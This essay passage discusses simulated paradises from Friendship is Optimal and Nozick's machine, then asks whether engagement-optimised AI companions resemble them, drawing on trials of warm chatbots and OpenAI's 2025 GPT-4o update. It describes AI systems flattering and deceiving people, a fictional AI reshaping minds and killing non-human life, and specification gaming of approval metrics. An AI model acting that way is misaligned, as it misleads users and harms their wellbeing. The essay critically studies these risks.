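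The companions are a related worry. David falls in love with a pony called Butterscotch, and after he uploads, the AI gives her a mind of her own and revises her history so that she was no longer constantly bullied. Her new life is kinder than her old one, but the AI designed it around David. The ponies in a resident's world are available for sex if the resident wants it, and they are happy and consent because the AI made sure they would. A resident might reasonably wonder whether he or she has any friends at all, or is dealing with the AI under many names. The AI may have good reason to supply friends of ordinary ability, since few people would enjoy spending every day with something better than them at everything.

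Outside Equestria, the AI turns the Earth, and later whole galaxies, into computers to run the game, and it kills every living thing that does not meet its definition of a human. It persuades one six-limbed alien species to upload because they happen to fit the definition, but it kills other intelligent species that do not. The residents will probably never find out, though many of them would surely care if they did. They are as badly deceived about this as the physicist, because they believe that all is well while the AI has left one of their values unsatisfied.

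Any goal of producing as much of something as possible could lead to the same killing, whether or not it involved ponies. *Being nicer than Clippy* points out that utilitarianism, given enough power, would also be "omnicidal" in theory, because living things are made of matter that could be producing pleasure more efficiently. An Equestria that ran on a few data centres and left the rest of the universe alone would avoid this problem, and its residents might hardly notice the difference.

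TV Tropes classes the novella as cosmic horror but notes that readers sometimes miss the message because the utopia looks so attractive, and that some would like to live there. Iceman has since retracted it as a forecast, arguing that language models learn human values from text and work nothing like Celest-A.I. The retraction concerns how an AI is likely to behave, so it doesn't settle whether the residents are well off.

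### What the people outside are owed

Many people who would otherwise accept a simulated paradise would refuse because somebody needs them. This objection applies even if the paradise is perfect for its occupant, and it gets stronger as more people leave. In *Friendship is Optimal*, those who leave include people doing essential but unsatisfying jobs, and life gets worse for everyone who stays behind.

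Turchin and a coauthor consider what might happen to a civilisation if many people withdrew in this way. They use "wireheading" for anything from opioids to brain implants and games designed by AI. They argue that as these become cheaper and stronger, people may stop working, having children or looking after their health. The worst kind would be easy to get and would become widespread before people recognised the danger. Unlike most global risks, it would also spread because people who enjoyed it recommended it to their friends.

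A medical report from 1986 describes a patient whose doctors had implanted electrodes in her brain to treat severe pain. She found that one of them also gave her erotic pleasure. She took to stimulating herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access, and then demanded the device back. Her family could not respect one of these choices without overriding the other. Someone who freely enters a simulated paradise may later make similarly conflicting choices, so their consent on entry is not enough.

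Turchin and a coauthor think it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction, although it could contribute to a collapse. They note that researchers killed the famous rats of 1954 for examination, whereas in the popular version the rats starved to death at the lever. In a 1976 experiment, many monkeys with unlimited access to stimulants died within days, but one was eating normally again by the thirteenth day of taking drugs. Turchin and the coauthor also argue that most people have no interest in trying opiates, and that natural selection would favour those who resist.

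They also expect a taste for variety to protect people, since few would settle for pressing one button forever. That is reassuring about wireheading, but less reassuring about a simulated paradise, which can offer as much variety as anyone wants. A smaller population is not necessarily bad if it shrinks because people prefer not to have children. But a simulation needs someone or something to maintain it, so even a strict hedonist living in one should worry about a collapse outside.

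Frischmann and Selinger imagine an extreme version with no plug, in which a network of smart devices covers the Earth and gives everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest cost. The cheapest way to do this may be to lower people's expectations until they are easy to please. The system would shape people's tastes and beliefs, and nobody could live outside it. They argue that building it would be equivalent to forcing everyone into Nozick's machine, and that a majority vote would not make it right, because future generations would have no say. If it were built over decades, people might also have learned to approve of it by the time it was finished.

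Every generation shapes the beliefs of the next, as Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge, so influencing what people want cannot be enough to condemn a system. Their better argument is that people in a world with no outside cannot discover that they would have preferred something else. Children who grow up in an unusual religious community, by contrast, can meet people who live differently and may decide to leave. A society could avoid the problem by keeping other ways of life going and making it easy to move between them. Chalmers's machine allows this, but Equestria does not.

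The philosopher Peter Singer was not persuaded when presented with the case. He replied that, as a fairly committed hedonist, he values democracy for what it achieves and not for its own sake. He thought optimum happiness for all sentient beings forever would be worth more, if the system really could provide it. This condition is demanding because it includes animals, and Iceman's AI would not meet it because it kills them.

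Frischmann and Selinger admit that the decision might be very difficult if the only alternative were the world as it is, with its poverty and disease, but reply that we can build much better worlds than either. Someone who doubts that may see the choice differently. In *A tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super AGI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says they would choose the world of *Friendship is Optimal* over the present one because it preserves so much of what they value. They add that this is different from calling it the best possible world.

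## Are AI companions and engagement-driven systems building one?

Nobody has built Nozick's machine, but many people already have an AI companion, meaning a chatbot they use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and about 4% did so every day. Most of these people had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not products designed for companionship. A company could build something like a Lotus-Eater Machine without intending to trap anyone, by training its product to increase the wrong metric, such as time spent using it.

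### How a score can go wrong

A company that runs a chatbot can measure how users rate a reply, how long they stay and whether they come back the next day, but it can't directly measure whether their lives are going better. A measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people care about is called a proxy objective. Engagement optimisation uses a proxy objective based on how much or how often people use the product. The company can train the model to raise this number, or it can test several versions and keep the one that scores highest. Both methods keep whatever raises the number, even if it doesn't help anyone.

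Imagine that a company tests three chatbot designs and asks users to rate each one out of 100 after a first conversation. Suppose that a year later, when the same users understood how the chatbot had affected them, we could also ask them to rate how much better or worse off it had left them, from −10 to 10.

| Design | Average rating | Value on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Curt adviser: accurate but cold | 62 | 3 |
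| Kind adviser: accurate and tactful, disagrees when it matters | 71 | 6 |
| Flatterer: agrees with everything and protests at goodbyes | 79 | −3 |

The rating is accurate for the first two designs, since users appreciate kindness and benefit from it. This gives the company some reason to trust the rating. But the Flatterer gets the highest rating, even though it is the only design that leaves people worse off.

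The product may also change what users want. After six months with the Flatterer, people might find disagreement rude and rate the kind adviser 60 instead of 71. The company could then survey its customers and truthfully report that they prefer the Flatterer. The same problem arises with Lars in *Friendship is Optimal*, who approved of his new life only after the AI had changed him.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep people attached. According to Scientific American, companion apps typically charge $10 to $20 a month for extra ways to customize a companion, and Replika, one of the best known, charges for some relationship types, such as spouse. A subscription business loses revenue if its customers make enough friends to cancel, though it does not necessarily want them to talk all day, because every reply costs it money.

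*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an AI told to maximise happiness gives everyone a perfect virtual life while their bodies waste away. This is an example of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its instructions but violates what people meant by them. The scenario requires an AI with a fixed goal and enough power to pursue it against opposition. Today's chatbot companies can still change the metric they optimise for when they see the results, as OpenAI did in 2025.

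### Training on approval: the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During one stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that changes to the model's memory and its use of newer data may also have contributed.

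Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, so it relied on the users' response and released the update. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

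The Flatterer won a real comparison, but it lasted only a few days, partly because user feedback after the launch helped expose it. People can notice crude flattery and complain about it. A model that was only a little too agreeable might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues ran two randomised trials, with 3,534 people in total, to find out what happens when a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its users. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can inspect and alter. As the model writes, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a second list, called a steering vector, that pushes the model towards joking, simulating emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing interest in the user's life. The altered model continues from *h* + *λv*, where *h* is its original state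 and *v* is the vector. Setting *λ* to 1 gave the warmest version, −1 gave the coldest, and 0 left the model unchanged.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person would discuss emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model would remember earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the warm versions (*λ* above 0) with the cold ones (*λ* below 0) in the main trial. Except for the two health measures, the figures are points on a 0–100 scale.

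| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | 11 higher |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | 4 higher |
| How helpful | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No clear difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

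The warm versions lost most of their advantage because people tired of them a little and, at about the same rate, grew to like the cold ones. But sadness at the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, people felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the warm versions. In a good friendship the early excitement also fades, but the friends usually come to understand each other better.

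Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but not always. Some people keep smoking long after they stop enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues think something similar, though much milder, happened in their study. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. Giving people a warm version instead of a cold one produced about one extra case for every 23 people. For people who had a warm version and also discussed emotional topics, it was about one extra case for every 11.

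These numbers are not large, and separation distress is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are also sad when a holiday ends. Warmth also raised the wish for future AI companionship, which is closer to wanting. The largest group, at 45%, came to both like and want the AI more, as we would expect if many of them simply enjoyed it.

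In the trial, people who used a warm chatbot for four weeks ended up with almost exactly the same emotional health as those who used a cold one, with a margin of error of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed their feelings ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the second trial suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had no effect, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

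A company that collects ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. It would also have a reason to choose the wrong amount of warmth, because the most engaging version, a moderate one with a *λ* of about 0.5, also produced the strongest attachment and the greatest wish for more. The warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a *λ* of about 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023.

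### Does heavy use make people lonely?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Design affected how much people used the product. On average, they spent 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one.

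Participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk more. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have been due to the season.

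For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people with text, which goes against the idea that engaging designs are the dangerous ones. This advantage faded among heavy users. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the voice made people talk for longer, and comparing people at equal usage leaves out any harm from that extra time.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. Only 12% of the participants said they used the service mainly for companionship, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in terms such as friend, companion or partner. People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than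 other users. The gap was wider among those whose main purpose was companionship and who used chatbots heavily or confided in them a lot.

The study cannot show cause because it surveyed people at only one point in time, though it also collected chat histories from 237 of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being in the survey. Stanford University (2026), announcing the results, nevertheless wrote that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse".

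Studies that follow people over time provide slightly better evidence. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes one in which loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, which then seemed to lead to more loneliness. The second effect did not appear when the researchers measured social connection instead, and they called their analysis exploratory. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* summarises a study led by Aalto University in Finland, covering a two-year period. It found that companions gave comfort in the short term, but also found signs that they may later draw people away from important relationships.

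### The case for companions

Many of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed said their companions gave them emotional support, eased their loneliness and improved their moods, although some also mentioned using the chatbot too much or withdrawing from people. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness in the short term, and one in which they may have helped prevent suicides. Users can talk to a companion at any hour without being judged.

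In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts, using the name Vera, describes her relationship with Theodore, a customised version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. She first used AI for tasks such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. She says that she never set out to find a companion and that it "just kind of happened". Vera knows that Theodore is a chatbot, and their relationship isn't bad for her just because it began by accident, since many marriages begin that way too.

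We cannot learn from a testimonial how someone would have fared without the chatbot, or from a trial's average how Vera is doing. The two randomised trials recruited broad samples of adults, most of whom were not isolated. Someone who is housebound, or whose friends have died, might benefit much more. The survey offers little support for this hope, because chatbot companionship was associated with lower well-being to about the same extent among people with few close friends and relatives as among people with many. But this correlation, like the survey's others, does not establish cause and effect.

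Developers have also adopted rules against encouraging dependence. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as unhealthy attachment that could replace real support or interfere with daily life, as Search Engine Journal reports, and it trains ChatGPT to encourage users with this attachment to contact other people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. That figure comes from OpenAI's own evaluations and covers conversations about distress in general. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

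The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version lists human agency among its five main values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that comes close to the distinction between the two columns of scores in the invented example. The passage warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and suggests that the model help users consider what they might regret, such as sending an angry email. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, which would be paternalistic. The model should help people reflect and then leave the decision to them.

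This is a sensible position, and a company that followed it would not build the Flatterer. But KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the document describes intended behaviour, and quotes OpenAI's admission that its live models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when thumbs-up data and favourable user tests helped a sycophantic model get released. Written rules are unlikely to be enough if the company chooses between models using a metric that favours those that break the rules.

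### How far the comparison holds

AI companions do fairly well against the checklist of complaints about fictional paradises. Their users chose to start, know that they are talking to a chatbot and can close the app. They are not physically confined, and the average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent about five minutes a day using the chatbot.

Knowing that something is a chatbot does not, however, settle what people believe about it. Four weeks with a warm version made participants in the British trial see it as more of a friend, and left them about five points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, although most still thought they are not. A flattering chatbot can also mislead people about their own lives. Vera knows where she is, unlike the characters in most Lotus-Eater stories, whose false beliefs start with their surroundings. But someone whose chatbot praises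 every poem and takes their side in every quarrel may end up with a false picture of their own talent or marriage.

The freedom to leave also matters less if the product changes whether people want to leave. Nobody held Odysseus's men captive, but they still had to be dragged away weeping. These studies found no effect nearly that strong, and most people can still stop despite a six-point rise in the wish for AI companionship. But companies can end or change the relationship without asking users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved after an update altered their companion's personality, much as Aquaman and Mera mourned a son who had never existed.

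The biggest difference is that the product does not deliver paradise. Nozick's machine would give its occupant everything they wanted for life, whereas the warm chatbot gave people a small lift in mood that faded within weeks and a slightly stronger wish for more. In that respect it is closer to the wire in the rat's brain, which may also have produced more wanting than liking.

People can therefore object to a product like this without deciding whether contact with reality is good in itself. A hedonist has no reason to recommend something that people miss more as they enjoy it less, particularly if it takes time away from something more pleasant. The disagreement between hedonists and Nozick would return if someone built a companion that kept its users happy for decades.
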